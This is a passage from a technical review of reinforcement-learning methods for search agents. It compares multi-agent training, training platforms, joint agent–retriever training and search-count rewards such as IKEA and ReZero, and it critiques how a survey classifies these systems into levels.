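LEAD-RL scores only one percentage point higher than supervised fine-tuning. That is about 13 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions and could easily be chance. Fine-tuning accounts for the other 14.5 of the 15.5 points gained over the original model. Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect on critical steps, cutting them from 403 to 244, but fine-tuning had raised them from 251. Reinforcement learning seems to have kept the accuracy that fine-tuning added while removing the extra steps.

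This experiment also bears on the Kimi Team's decision to freeze the sub-agents, because training only the main agent didn't work well here. Wu and colleagues suggest one reason is that if the same updated model plays both roles after training, the main agent works with sub-agents that differ from the ones it trained with. However, this result doesn't show that the Kimi Team made the wrong choice, because Wu and colleagues' version had no reward for starting sub-agents or finishing subtasks, and it began from a model that had already learned to delegate.

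M-GRPO and LEAD-RL, which evaluate each sub-agent's work separately, both did better than versions with frozen sub-agents. Wu and colleagues' system used only a shared score and gained just 0.6 points from training its sub-agents. The Kimi Team's concern about ambiguous credit therefore looks justified, but a reasonably good judge may address it better than freezing the sub-agents. The judge adds work to training because it has to read every report.

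### Is a team better than one agent?

A team could be better than a single agent because its members can specialise, search at the same time, and each work with a short, tidy context instead of one very long history.

The evidence for specialised weights is limited. Park and colleagues found that separate adapters for searching and answering eventually outperformed a shared one. But the M-GRPO experiments don't include a shared model, and LEAD-RL succeeded with one. Different prompts and separate contexts may provide most of the benefit.

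Wu and colleagues tested several models on BrowseComp with and without sub-agents, under the same budget:

| Model | Without sub-agents | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| Ling-3-Flash | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| Ling-3-Flash after fine-tuning and LEAD-RL | 66.5 | 73.5 |

The three larger models gained 6 to 9 points from delegation without Wu and colleagues' training. Ling-3-Flash, the smallest, lost a point from delegation before training and gained seven after it. Training may therefore matter most for models that can't already delegate well. However, the trained model had practised with sub-agents, so taking them away puts it at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would be with the same model trained for just as long to work alone.

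Context is the hardest of the three benefits to separate from the others. With a single agent, Kimi K2.5 got most of the improvement that its swarm gave by discarding old history. A comparison of one agent with several should therefore give the single agent a way to manage a long history. Otherwise, it will mostly measure how often that agent runs out of context.

It should also have the same amount of computation. Counting critical steps favours teams, because work done in parallel adds little to the count. That makes sense for a user waiting for an answer, but not for whoever pays for the processors. Wu and colleagues do count tokens, and their trained system used about 337,000 per question, compared with 331,000 for the untrained one. They give these figures only for runs with sub-agents, so it is unclear how many tokens delegation itself adds.

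A proper test would give one agent and a team the same starting model, training data and total number of tokens, in training and at inference. The single agent could use its extra tokens for a longer search or for several independent attempts followed by a vote. Independent attempts are an important comparison because they can run in parallel, like a team, but need no orchestrator.

Results from different papers don't suggest that teams are decisively more accurate than single agents. Wu and colleagues also applied LEAD-RL to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and reached 70.0% on BrowseComp. Bathys 27B, a single agent built on another Qwen3.6 model, scored 80.5% with compressed context and repeated self-checks. The two systems use different software and different models, and the LEAD-RL model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. But a single agent that manages its context well is a strong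 competitor, and a team is easier to justify when a task splits into independent parts and speed matters.

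## System-level training and the platforms that bear its name

Lin and colleagues define the system level as covering whole search infrastructures and how they allocate resources. Taken literally, this would mean training the search engine as well as the agent, and perhaps also the rules for how much to search for each question. But four of the five works they list at this level (verl, VerlTool, AgentGym-RL and RAG-Gym) are platforms for training and comparing agents. The fifth, Chain-of-Agents, is a method for training one model.

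### verl and VerlTool

Reinforcement learning on a language model alternates between generating attempts and updating the weights. Each job runs best with the model split across the processors in a different way, so the software has to rearrange the weights each time it switches. *HybridFlow* (2024), the paper behind verl, describes software that does this without keeping redundant copies of the weights in memory. The software also uses an algorithm to allocate training processors among the models, but this allocation doesn't involve reinforcement learning. In the paper's tests, HybridFlow ran 1.53 to 20.57 times faster than earlier systems.

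verl handles the model, and VerlTool adds a common interface to tools such as search engines, databases and code interpreters. A researcher can add a tool by writing a short Python file, without touching the training code. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *VerlTool*, also removed a common source of delay. (This is a different team from the one behind s3.) Many earlier systems wait until every attempt in a batch has written its next action before they run any tool calls. VerlTool runs each call as soon as it is ready. On eight H100 processors, this cut the time for generating deep-search attempts from 193 to 98 seconds, though it saved only about a fifth to a quarter on database and mathematics tasks. (ASearcher's asynchronous training goes further, because it also updates the weights while other attempts are still running.)

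Platforms can also prevent subtle tokenization errors. If the software joins the model's query and the search results into one string before converting them to tokens, characters on either side of the join can merge into a token that the model never wrote. Training would then adjust the probability of the wrong token. VerlTool converts the two parts separately, so it can always identify which tokens to mask.

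### AgentGym-RL: gradually allowing more turns

*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides environments for web navigation, search, games, tasks in a simulated grid world and science experiments, all with the same interface. The researchers used it to study how many turns an agent should have during training. In the search environment, a limit of ten turns gave faster progress at first, but performance soon collapsed. With a limit of five, training was more stable, but performance stopped improving earlier. They therefore start with a low limit and raise it in stages, a method they call ScalingInter-RL.

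They tested Qwen2.5-7B on the seven usual question sets. Their percentages fit a test of 50 questions from each set and 100 from MuSiQue, which gives these numbers of correct answers:

| Training | General questions (of 150) | Multi-hop questions (of 250) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 29 | 18.75% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 70 | 66 | 34.00% |
| With a gradually raised limit | 84 | 69 | 38.25% |

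Gradually raising the limit added 17 correct answers, few enough that chance could explain some of them. Of the 17, 14 were on general questions, where one search is often enough. If the method worked by teaching longer searches, the multi-hop questions should have benefited most. Perhaps the early stages, with their low limit, mainly taught the agent to search and answer more reliably.

A high turn limit doesn't always cause collapse, since ASearcher trained with up to 128 turns. It started from a much larger model that could already reason well, so the right schedule probably depends on the starting model.

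Xi and colleagues also compared GRPO with REINFORCE++, another algorithm without a value model. In the search environment, the 7B model scored 34.00% with GRPO and 24.00% with REINFORCE++. The 3B model scored 25.75% with GRPO and 13.25% with REINFORCE++, which was no better than its 13.50% before training. Jin and colleagues, however, had found plain REINFORCE better than GRPO on much the same question sets. REINFORCE and REINFORCE++ aren't identical, but the contrast is a reason to be careful about calling any algorithm best for search.

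### RAG-Gym: prompts, training and critics

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, built RAG-Gym to compare ways of improving a search agent. They kept the retriever the same and varied the agent's prompted workflow, its training, and whether a critic (a second model that scores possible actions) helped it choose what to do next.

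Their best workflow, Re²Search, has the model draft its reasoning and a tentative answer before each search. The model then finds the first claim its evidence doesn't support and searches for that. On the Le Guin question, it might draft "Le Guin wrote the novel and attended Radcliffe" and first search for the novel's author. Re²Search did better than ReAct, Search-o1 and the other workflows both before and after training.

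For training, they took 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and kept the untrained agent's successful attempts. At each step they sampled several possible next actions, and GPT-4o ranked them by whether they were useful, whether they repeated earlier work and whether it was already time to answer. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the preferred actions. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also learns from the rejected ones. For a preferred action a⁺ and a rejected action a⁻, it increases

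Δ = log( π(a⁺) / π₀(a⁺) ) − log( π(a⁻) / π₀(a⁻) )

where π is the current model's probability and π₀ the starting model's. If the preferred query rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the rejected one falls from 0.2 to 0.1, Δ is log 1.5 − log 0.5, or about 1.10. The third option was PPO, with a reward model trained on the same rankings.

Imitation was enough for agents that searched once or not at all. Multi-step agents gained more from DPO and PPO, and DPO worked best for Re²Search. This is probably because an agent in a long search can waste a step in many more ways than it can use one well, and imitation has no examples of what to avoid.

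After training on attempts by Llama-3.1-8B, the critic also improved a different model, raising GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 76.8% to 78.1%. Giving the critic more candidate actions helped only up to a point. In another MedQA test, accuracy fell from 72.8% with 15 candidates per step to 71.2% with 20, perhaps because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad action that the critic overrates.

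RAG-Gym also provides evidence about where step rewards should come from. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a critic trained on GPT-4o's rankings led to an F1 of 57.9, compared with 55.6 for one trained only on final answers and 49.6 for one trained on simulated continuations. Xiong and colleagues attribute the lowest score to the simulation counting bad searches as good when the model reaches the right answer from memory.

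The complete system, Re²Search++, combines the workflow, DPO and the critic. It retrieved more of the right documents than Search-R1 and did better on Bamboogle, which neither system was trained on. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to supervising the search process, but Re²Search++ also has a different workflow and a critic that picks from several candidate actions at every step, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of supervision. Lin and colleagues describe DPO as free of reinforcement learning, so by their account the best agent in RAG-Gym didn't learn its policy through reinforcement learning.

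### Chain-of-Agents

Chain-of-Agents is unusual in this group because it isn't a platform. Its full title, as cited in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, includes "multi-agent distillation and agentic RL". Distillation here means training one model to reproduce the work of a team by playing each role in turn. Reinforcement learning then improves that model.

This training updates the weights of a single agent, although its division of labour resembles that of multi-agent training. Reinforcement learning has no control over the search engine or the surrounding infrastructure, so it is hard to see what makes the training system-level.

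### Agentic-R: training the agent and retriever in turn

The retriever is the most obvious part of a search system to train next. All the systems described so far keep it fixed, including MMOA-RAG, which trains three roles together.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-R*, trained both the agent and the retriever, one after the other. The agent started as Qwen2.5-7B and the retriever as E5. Each round works like this:

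1. The agent trains with PPO for exactly correct answers, as in Search-R1, while the retriever stays fixed.
2. The trained agent answers the training questions again, and the retriever finds 20 candidate passages for each of its queries.
3. For each candidate, the agent continues the attempt with only that passage as the result of the query. The software records whether the final answer is correct.
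4. A 72B language model scores each candidate from 0 to 100 for how well it answers the query.
5. The software ranks the candidates by final correctness, and then by relevance. The top passage becomes the good example if it led to a correct answer and scored at least 60. Otherwise the software discards the query.
6. The retriever trains on the good passage and 15 worse ones.

Suppose the agent searches for Le Guin's education. A passage listing both her degrees is highly relevant, but if the agent misreads it and answers "Columbia University", another passage will rank higher. The retriever can therefore learn to find passages that this agent reads correctly, much as s3's searcher can learn to suit its generator. Labelling takes a lot of computation, though, since a question with two searches needs 40 continuations.

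The last step uses contrastive learning, which moves the vector for a query closer to the good passage and away from the bad ones. For input x and good passage z⁺, the training minimises

loss = −log( exp(sim(x, z⁺)) / Σ exp(sim(x, z)) )

where "sim" is the similarity of two vectors and the sum covers the good passage and all the bad ones. With one bad passage that is just as similar as the good one, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. It falls towards zero as the good passage pulls ahead.

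Retrievers for research agents usually receive only the current query, as *AgentIR* (2026) points out. Liu and colleagues also give their retriever the original question, and leaving the question out lowered the average score by 0.7 points.

#### What each round added

| Agent | Retriever | Average EM over seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| First round | E5, untrained | about 39.7 |
| First round | First round | 42.3 |
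| Second round | First round | 44.1 |
| Second round | Second round | 45.0 |

Each update added less than the one before, and a third round slightly lowered the score. Liu and colleagues conclude that the process converges after two rounds. That fits the shrinking gains, although different training questions might have allowed further progress. They don't include an agent that trained for a second round with E5, so some of the second agent's 1.9-point gain could come from training differences other than the better retriever.

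The retriever's contribution is easier to isolate, because one can swap retrievers and keep the same agent. The second-round agent scored 41.7 with E5 and 41.8 with REPLUG, a retriever trained for systems that search once. This comparison favours Agentic-R, because the agent was trained with Agentic-R's first-round version. With two agents not involved in its training, R1-Searcher and SimpleDeepSearcher, Agentic-R still beat the next-best retriever by 2.0 and 1.7 points. More than half of its advantage therefore seems to carry over to other agents, and the rest may come from the agent and retriever adapting to each other.

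The better retriever also saved searches. Compared with REPLUG, it reduced the average number by about 10% on HotpotQA and 15% on TriviaQA.

### Dense and graph retrieval under the same training

E5 and Agentic-R are dense retrievers, which compare a query's vector with the vectors of separate passages. Graph retrieval first organises the text into a network, for instance by linking passages that mention the same person, and can follow those links at search time. If the graph already connects *The Dispossessed* to Le Guin, and Le Guin to Radcliffe, an agent can follow that chain in one search instead of two.

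Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, tested whether an agent's repeated searches make such graphs unnecessary. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on questions from NQ and HotpotQA, using either a dense retriever or one of five graph retrievers. The table averages the share of responses that contained the correct answer, over three general and three multi-hop question sets:

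| System | General | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| One search, dense | 45.8 | 25.2 |
| One search, best graph | 46.3 | 52.4 |
| Trained agent, dense | 48.6 | 27.9 |
| Trained agent, best graph | 49.7 | 53.5 |

On multi-hop questions, changing the retriever made about ten times as much difference as training the agent. On general questions, the choice of retriever hardly mattered, and the agent with the dense retriever was slightly ahead on NQ.

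The gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. The graph rows use the best of the five graphs on each question set, which favours them. The metric also favours long responses, so it may understate the gains from training. In Jin and colleagues' tests, which used exact match and much more training data, training more than tripled plain RAG's score on MuSiQue.

On HotpotQA, the trained dense agent had a recall of 81.7% and an answer score of 34.8, while the agent with HippoRAG2, a graph that links entities, had a recall of 83.5% and an answer score of 53.7. A difference of about two points in recall can't easily explain a 19-point difference in answer scores. The graph may return the evidence in a form that is easier to use, or with fewer misleading passages. The dense retriever searched the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and if the graphs covered a smaller collection, the agents using them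 would also have had fewer wrong passages to choose from.

Graphs take a lot of work to build because a language model has to extract the entities and facts in advance, so Fan and colleagues still recommend dense retrieval for general questions. The graph's advantage also shrank as the model grew, from an average of 14.7 points at 3B to 9.8 at 7B over four question sets. A strong enough agent might therefore need the graph much less.

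An agent's score thus depends partly on its search engine, so comparing agents that use different engines can be very misleading. When the engine can't change, the agent can still adapt its queries to it. *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* (2026) describes training a query rewriter this way, using GRPO and a reward based on how highly one particular retriever ranks the right passage.

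### Training several parts at once

Agentic-R freezes one part while it trains the other, whereas *CoSearch* trains its ranker and agent in the same run, both with GRPO. A fixed retriever finds 50 passages, the ranker (a 7B model) chooses and orders five of them, and the agent reads those five.

GRPO compares several outputs for the same input, but the ranker never gets quite the same input twice, because eight attempts at the Le Guin question will contain differently worded queries. Trying eight rankings for every search would solve this, but each ranking changes everything that follows, so with three searches per attempt, the software would need 8 × 8³ = 4,096 attempts per question.

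CoSearch instead groups queries that share most of their words. "Ursula K. Le Guin undergraduate college" and "Ursula K. Le Guin undergraduate education" share five of their six words, which gives an F1 of 0.83, above the threshold of 0.8. The software ignores groups with fewer than three queries. The ranker's reward combines the position of passages containing the answer with the F1 of the agent's final answer. If such a passage was available but the ranker placed it badly, only the position counts, so the ranker gets no credit when the agent answers correctly by luck.

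| Ranking method | F1 with a 7B agent | F1 with a 3B agent |
|---|---|---|
| No ranker | 0.546 | 0.440 |
| Ranker trained beforehand, then fixed | 0.553 | 0.460 |
| Ranker and agent trained together | 0.568 | 0.471 |
| Passages containing the answer moved to the top | 0.626 | 0.558 |

The last row is meant to show how much a better ranker could help. Its ranking relies on knowing the answer, so no real ranker could match it in general. A system can still score higher than this row, because knowing the answer doesn't help with a search whose purpose is to find the author. The jointly trained 7B system scored very slightly higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

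Joint training lowered the 7B score to 0.549, below that of the fixed ranker, when the software put all the ranker's calls for a question into one group even when their queries differed. Joint training with a 3B ranker failed completely because the smaller model couldn't reliably write a valid ordering of 50 passages.

Neither CoSearch nor Agentic-R trains the search budget. CoSearch caps searches at six and returns five passages for each, and Agentic-R allows five turns with three passages. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) comes closer, criticising existing methods for fixing the retriever, the number of candidates and the amount of text returned. It proposes training an agent to build its retrievals from simpler operations, which gives the agent more control over each search but doesn't train the retriever's weights together with the agent and the budget.

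#### Why the parts are hard to train together

The main obstacle is that each part produces the others' training data. The retriever learns from the agent's queries, and the agent learns from the passages the retriever returns. The search budget affects both, since an agent with only two searches has to ask broader questions than one with ten.

If the retriever gets better at connecting novels with their authors' biographies, the agent may stop searching for the author separately, which makes the retriever's training examples for that query less relevant. Labels can also go out of date, because a later version of the agent may correctly interpret a passage that misled an earlier one.

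Training components in turns, as OPERA does with its roles, keeps the target fixed during each stage. Training them at the same time uses fresher data, but the target keeps changing. Park and colleagues, who train a searcher and a generator together, note that their theoretical analysis doesn't guarantee that real training will converge. Keeping the training environment fixed also has a drawback. According to *SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a fixed environment gradually stops matching what a tool-using agent needs to learn, so SEAL adapts the environment to the agent's current failures.

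Training a dense retriever is also difficult in practice, because changing how it represents passages means recomputing the vector of every passage in the collection, which may be 21 million for Wikipedia. Agentic-R does this only once per round, and CoSearch avoids it by training the ranker alone. Users can't retrain a commercial web search engine, although they could put a trained ranker on top of it.

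Adding a trainable budget could make the process still less stable. If the retriever is poor at first and every search is penalized, the agent may learn to stop searching, which leaves the retriever with no queries to learn from. AI-SearchPlanner collapsed to a single search even with a fixed retriever. A safer approach might be to keep the budget fixed until the agent and retriever work well together, and then begin to penalize searches.

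## Systems that fit more than one level

Lin and colleagues assign levels twice. One table groups systems by level, and a longer one gives each system's level next to its algorithm, reward and datasets. About 55 systems appear in both, nearly all with the same level in each. These are the exceptions:

| System | Level in the grouping table | Level in the longer table |
|---|---|---|
| IKEA | Single-agent | Step |
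| ReZero | Single-agent | Step |
| Search Wisely | Step | Single-agent |
| DeepResearcher | Single-agent and module | Module |
| DeepRetrieval | Single-agent | "Single-level" |

"Single-level" is presumably a slip for "single-agent", and tables this long may well contain other errors. But IKEA, ReZero and Search Wisely would be hard to place even if the tables had none. Each trains one model to run the whole search, which makes it single-agent, but uses a reward that depends on the searches, which suggests the step level.

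The same problem arises with systems whose labels agree across the two tables. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) describes a reward that, much like IKEA's, encourages the model to rely less on external search, but both tables label R1-Searcher++ single-agent. Pangu DeepDiver rewards extra searches, like ReZero, and both tables also label it single-agent.

### IKEA: a reward for searching less

Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, introduced IKEA to stop agents from looking up facts they already know. An attempt in the wrong format gets −1. Otherwise

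reward = answer reward + search reward

The answer reward is the exact match (EM) score. If the answer is correct after n searches, the search reward is 0.6 × (1 − n/3), where 3 is the maximum number of searches. If the answer is wrong, the search reward is 0.05 when the model searched at least once and 0 when it didn't. The totals are:

| Searches | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
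| 1 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The 0.05 encourages the model to search when its memory fails. (Lin and colleagues' survey describes this term as a small penalty, but it is a small bonus.)

In the Le Guin group, attempts 1 and 3 searched twice, attempts 2 and 4 searched once, and only attempts 1 and 4 were correct. The rewards for attempts 1 to 4 would be 1.2, 0.05, 0.05 and 1.4. Huang and colleagues train with GRPO, which turns these into advantages of +0.83, −0.99, −0.99 and +1.15, one for each whole attempt. Attempt 4 gets the highest advantage because the model remembered the author. Attempt 1 gets less credit than attempt 4 for both its queries and its correct answer, because the reward doesn't identify which search was avoidable.

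IKEA's reward therefore counts steps but is still one score for the whole trajectory. *SAAS* (2026) describes a similar reward and calls it trajectory-level. This reward applies only when the answer is fully correct. On questions that need searching, it penalises only searches beyond a minimum number. With a penalty of 0.1 per search and a minimum of two, a third search would lower the reward by 0.1.

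#### What the search reward achieved

Huang and colleagues tested IKEA on four question sets, each split equally into easy and hard questions. A question counted as easy if Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered it correctly from memory at least once in several tries. With the 7B instruct model, IKEA reached 50.1% EM with 0.91 searches per question, compared with 45.0% and 1.85 searches for Search-R1.

An experiment with the 3B instruct model shows what the search reward contributed:

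| Reward | Average EM (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 48.4 | 1.07 |
| No bonus for searching before a wrong answer | 43.2 | 0.89 |
| No search reward at all | 48.6 | 1.86 |

The search reward cut the number of searches by more than 40% and left accuracy almost unchanged. Search-R1 scored 45.9% at this size. IKEA was more accurate, probably because of its prompt and its training set, which contained equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

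The 43.2 average is probably too low because it includes a score of 0.21% on the hard half of 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the other two versions scored 20.7% and 25.2%. If the 0.21 is a fraction that should have been written as 21%, the average becomes about 45.8. Removing the bonus would then still lower the average, but only by about half as much.

It is less clear that the models learned to recognize what they don't know. Three of the four trained versions made almost exactly one search per question on Natural Questions and PopQA, whether the question was easy or hard. Only the 7B instruct model clearly adapted, averaging 0.59 searches per question on the easy part of Natural Questions and 0.89 on the hard part. Models trained with one score per attempt can apparently learn when to search, but these more often learned to search once every time.

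### ReZero: a reward for searching again

In *ReZero*, Dao and Le (2025) wanted nearly the opposite, an agent that keeps trying when its first search fails. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a small collection of documents about the Apollo 3 mission. The model earns reward for answering correctly, using the right format and retrieving the right piece of text. It also earns a retry reward for every search after the first if it finishes with a complete answer, even an incorrect one.

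Dao and Le mention that the payment could shrink with each retry. Lin and colleagues write this as

retry reward = 1 + γ + γ² + …

with one term per retry, and 0 if the format is invalid. If γ is 0.5, two searches earn 1, three earn 1.5 and four earn 1.75.

The formula doesn't distinguish a retry from the next step of a multi-hop question. In the Le Guin group, attempts 1 and 3 each made a second search for a different fact, and both would earn a retry reward of 1. Suppose a correct answer also earns 1 and nothing else counts. The four attempts then score 2, 0, 1 and 1, so the wrong attempt 3 ties with the correct attempt 4, and both get an advantage of 0. Training therefore stops discouraging attempt 3's wrong answer along with its good queries.

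As with IKEA, GRPO compares only total rewards, so it doesn't assign credit to individual searches. The survey also labels the reward inconsistently, with one table listing the retry reward as an outcome reward and another describing ReZero as combining outcome and process rewards.

ReZero's peak accuracy was 46.88% (15 of 32 test questions), compared with 25.00% (8 of 32) for a version without the retry reward. Dao and Le selected each version's peak using the same 32 questions, and both versions later fell to 0%, ReZero by step 450 and the other by step 700. The retry reward may well have helped, but the experiment is too small and unstable to show by how much.

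### Similar training, different levels

The level can also depend on how one describes the parts that stay fixed during training. MAO-ARAG and AI-SearchPlanner both use PPO to train a planner, with a reward that combines final-answer quality and cost. Lin and colleagues give both the same functional role, planner–executor orchestration, but classify MAO-ARAG as multi-agent and AI-SearchPlanner as module-level.

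MAO-ARAG's planner chooses among components, while AI-SearchPlanner's writes the search queries itself, but in both cases training changes only the planner's weights. AI-SearchPlanner would look multi-agent if its frozen generator were called an agent, and MAO-ARAG would look module-level if its components were called modules. Kimi K2.5's swarm, which has a trained orchestrator and frozen sub-agents, is just as ambiguous.

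Query writers are spread across even more levels. DeepRetrieval is single-agent, ConvSearch-R1 is step-level and s3 is module-level, although all three train a model to search and leave any answering to another model. DeepRetrieval and ConvSearch-R1 are especially similar, since each writes one query and is rewarded based on what the search engine returns.

### Re-sorting the systems

These cases suggest that the levels mix three separate properties: which weights change, what the reward measures, and where the credit lands. The table separates the three for eleven systems:

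| System | Survey's level | Weights that change | What the reward measures | Where credit lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Single-agent | Whole agent | Answer | Whole attempt |
| IKEA | Single-agent or step | Whole agent | Answer and number of searches | Whole attempt |
| ReZero | Single-agent or step | Whole agent | Answer, retrieved text and retries | Whole attempt |
| AutoRefine | Step | Whole agent | Answer and notes on the evidence | Whole attempt |
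| StepSearch | Step | Whole agent | Answer, queries and documents found | Individual searches, as well as the whole attempt |
| DeepRetrieval | Single-agent | Query writer | Retrieved documents | Whole output |
| ConvSearch-R1 | Step | Query writer | Rank of the right passage | Whole output |
| s3 | Module | Searcher | Frozen generator's answer | Whole search |
| AI-SearchPlanner | Module | Planner | Frozen generator's answer, search quality and cost | Whole search |
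| MAO-ARAG | Multi-agent | Planner | Final answer and cost | Planner's output |
| MMOA-RAG | Multi-agent | One model in three roles | Final answer and a penalty for each role | Each role |

Five of these systems have a step-level label in at least one of the survey's tables, but only StepSearch assigns credit to individual searches. IKEA, ReZero and AutoRefine add information about the search to a single total reward, and ConvSearch-R1 has only one step to reward.

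Lin and colleagues write that module- and step-level training can improve local behaviour without retraining the full model. This is true of s3, which leaves the answer-writer unchanged. But StepSearch, a step-level method, updates the model that both searches and answers, as Search-R1 does, so choosing step-level training does not always avoid retraining the agent.

#### Rare and empty combinations

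Most of the systems in the table assign credit to the whole attempt, whatever their reward measures. Few systems reward only the final outcome but assign separate credit to each step. GiGPO is the clearest example of these, because it compares actions taken from the same state without scoring the actions themselves.

No system in the table both trains a searcher alongside a frozen generator and gives each search separate credit. Orion comes close. It trains models of 350 million to 1.2 billion parameters to search over several turns and rewards each turn for the similarity and rank of the results, according to *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025). But those rewards measure retrieval, so they don't show whether a particular generator can use the results.

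Nothing obvious rules out this combination. The software could measure how much each search raises the frozen generator's probability of the correct answer, as IGPO does with the agent's own probability. This would require access to the generator's probabilities, which a commercial model may not provide. In that case, a builder could have the generator write a trial answer after each search, though this would take more computation.

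The table also has no system that trains several agents and gives separate credit to each search within each agent's work. The finest unit of credit is the role in MMOA-RAG, and the sub-agent's run or report in the later methods M-GRPO and LEAD-RL. Finer credit might help when a sub-agent makes dozens of searches, but it would require judging both the sub-agent's contribution to the team and each search's contribution to the sub-agent.

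Training the retriever makes the levels even harder to apply. CoSearch trains both an agent and the model that ranks its documents. This could be called multi-agent training because two models learn together, module-level because the ranker is a component, or system-level because training extends to the search infrastructure. Listing which weights change describes the method without having to choose a level.

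### The case for the five levels

The five levels are still useful because they match how engineers usually divide a system. A team that can't change its answer generator needs to know about s3 and AI-SearchPlanner, while a team building an orchestrator needs to know about other multi-agent systems. It may therefore be reasonable to put MAO-ARAG and AI-SearchPlanner in different groups, since coordinating many components raises engineering problems that working with a single generator doesn't.

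Lin and colleagues also don't expect the levels to describe everything, since scope is one of their three dimensions, alongside what reinforcement learning is for and how researchers use it. Their longer table lists each system's reward separately, which shows that IKEA's reward is an outcome reward despite its step-level label. The table's main omission is credit assignment, or which tokens a reward affects. Readers can work that out from the training algorithm it names, but only if they know how that algorithm works.

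They describe the levels as a continuum, from individual behaviours through whole agents to whole systems. This is a fair response to demands for sharp boundaries, but it places systems on a single line even though the three properties can vary independently. StepSearch trains as much of the system as Search-R1 but assigns credit more finely, while s3 trains less of the system and assigns credit as broadly as Search-R1. Neither difference is consistently a move towards a smaller or larger scope.

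### How other surveys divide the field

Some surveys group systems by what the agent learns to do. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* places IKEA under "learning search necessity", together with R1-Searcher++, Frugal-RAG and SSRL. This grouping keeps IKEA and R1-Searcher++ together, whereas the five levels oddly separate them. But it also combines systems that are trained very differently. Frugal-RAG learns an explicit stop action, while SSRL trains the model to search its own memory and connects a real search engine only afterwards. *AdaSearch* (2025), which compares methods experimentally, instead groups IKEA with other reward-shaping baselines. That grouping reflects the form of the reward more than the behaviour it is meant to teach.

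The survey *Deep Research* is organized by the stages of a research task: planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. This structure works well for systems with a separate component for each stage. An end-to-end agent doesn't fit any single stage, because one reward trains its planning, queries and final answer together.

#### Agent or tool?

*Adaptation of Agentic AI* offers the closest alternative to sorting by training properties. It first sorts systems by whether training changes the agent or a tool. It then divides agents by whether the training signal comes from the result of a tool call (A1) or the agent's own output (A2), and tools by whether they are trained independently of any agent (T1) or learn from a frozen agent's output (T2).

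| Category | What changes | Source of the signal | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Agent | Result of a tool call | DeepRetrieval, ReZero |
| A2 | Agent | Agent's own output | Search-R1, StepSearch |
| T1 | Tool | No particular agent | Ordinary dense retrievers |
| T2 | Tool | Frozen agent's output | s3, AI-SearchPlanner |

This separates DeepRetrieval from Search-R1, whereas the five levels group them together. It also explains why DeepRetrieval gets a direct signal about its queries but learns nothing about answering, while Search-R1 must learn good queries from their effect on the answer.

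Mixed rewards are hard to classify here too. ReZero is in A1, although part of its reward depends on the final answer. StepSearch is in A2, although it computes information gain from a tool result, by comparing retrieved documents with the required ones. The classification also doesn't distinguish methods by where they assign credit, so it puts StepSearch and Search-R1 together. The survey acknowledges such boundary cases, noting that Rec-R1, a recommendation system, could be A1 or A2 depending on where in the process one computes the reward.

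The line between agent and tool is also debatable. In s3, the trained searcher makes all the search decisions, so calling it the tool and the frozen generator the agent seems backwards, though the labels make sense to someone adding search to an existing model. The survey's table appears to reverse the two models in AI-SearchPlanner, listing the 32B model as the tool and the 7B model as the agent. A system can also change category after training. A query writer like DeepRetrieval is trained as an A1 agent but becomes a T1 tool once a builder freezes it and connects it to another model.

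#### Several labels instead of one

Other surveys avoid giving each system a single label. In their survey of search agents, Xi and colleagues examine architecture, optimisation, application and evaluation separately, so a system can have several agents and any kind of reward without contradiction. The drawback is that some choices belong under two headings. For example, freezing s3's generator is a decision about both architecture and training.

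*The Landscape of LLM-Based Search Agents* compares systems by six fields: the type of task, where the evidence comes from, what counts as a unit of evidence, how the agent controls its search, what it produces, and how researchers evaluate it. These fields help readers decide whether two scores are comparable. For instance, DeepResearcher and Search-R1 differ in their source of evidence.

The six fields are less useful for comparing training methods. Search-R1 and StepSearch both search a fixed copy of Wikipedia, read passages and give short answers that researchers score against reference answers. Almost all their differences, including StepSearch's separate rewards for each search, fall under one field, control.
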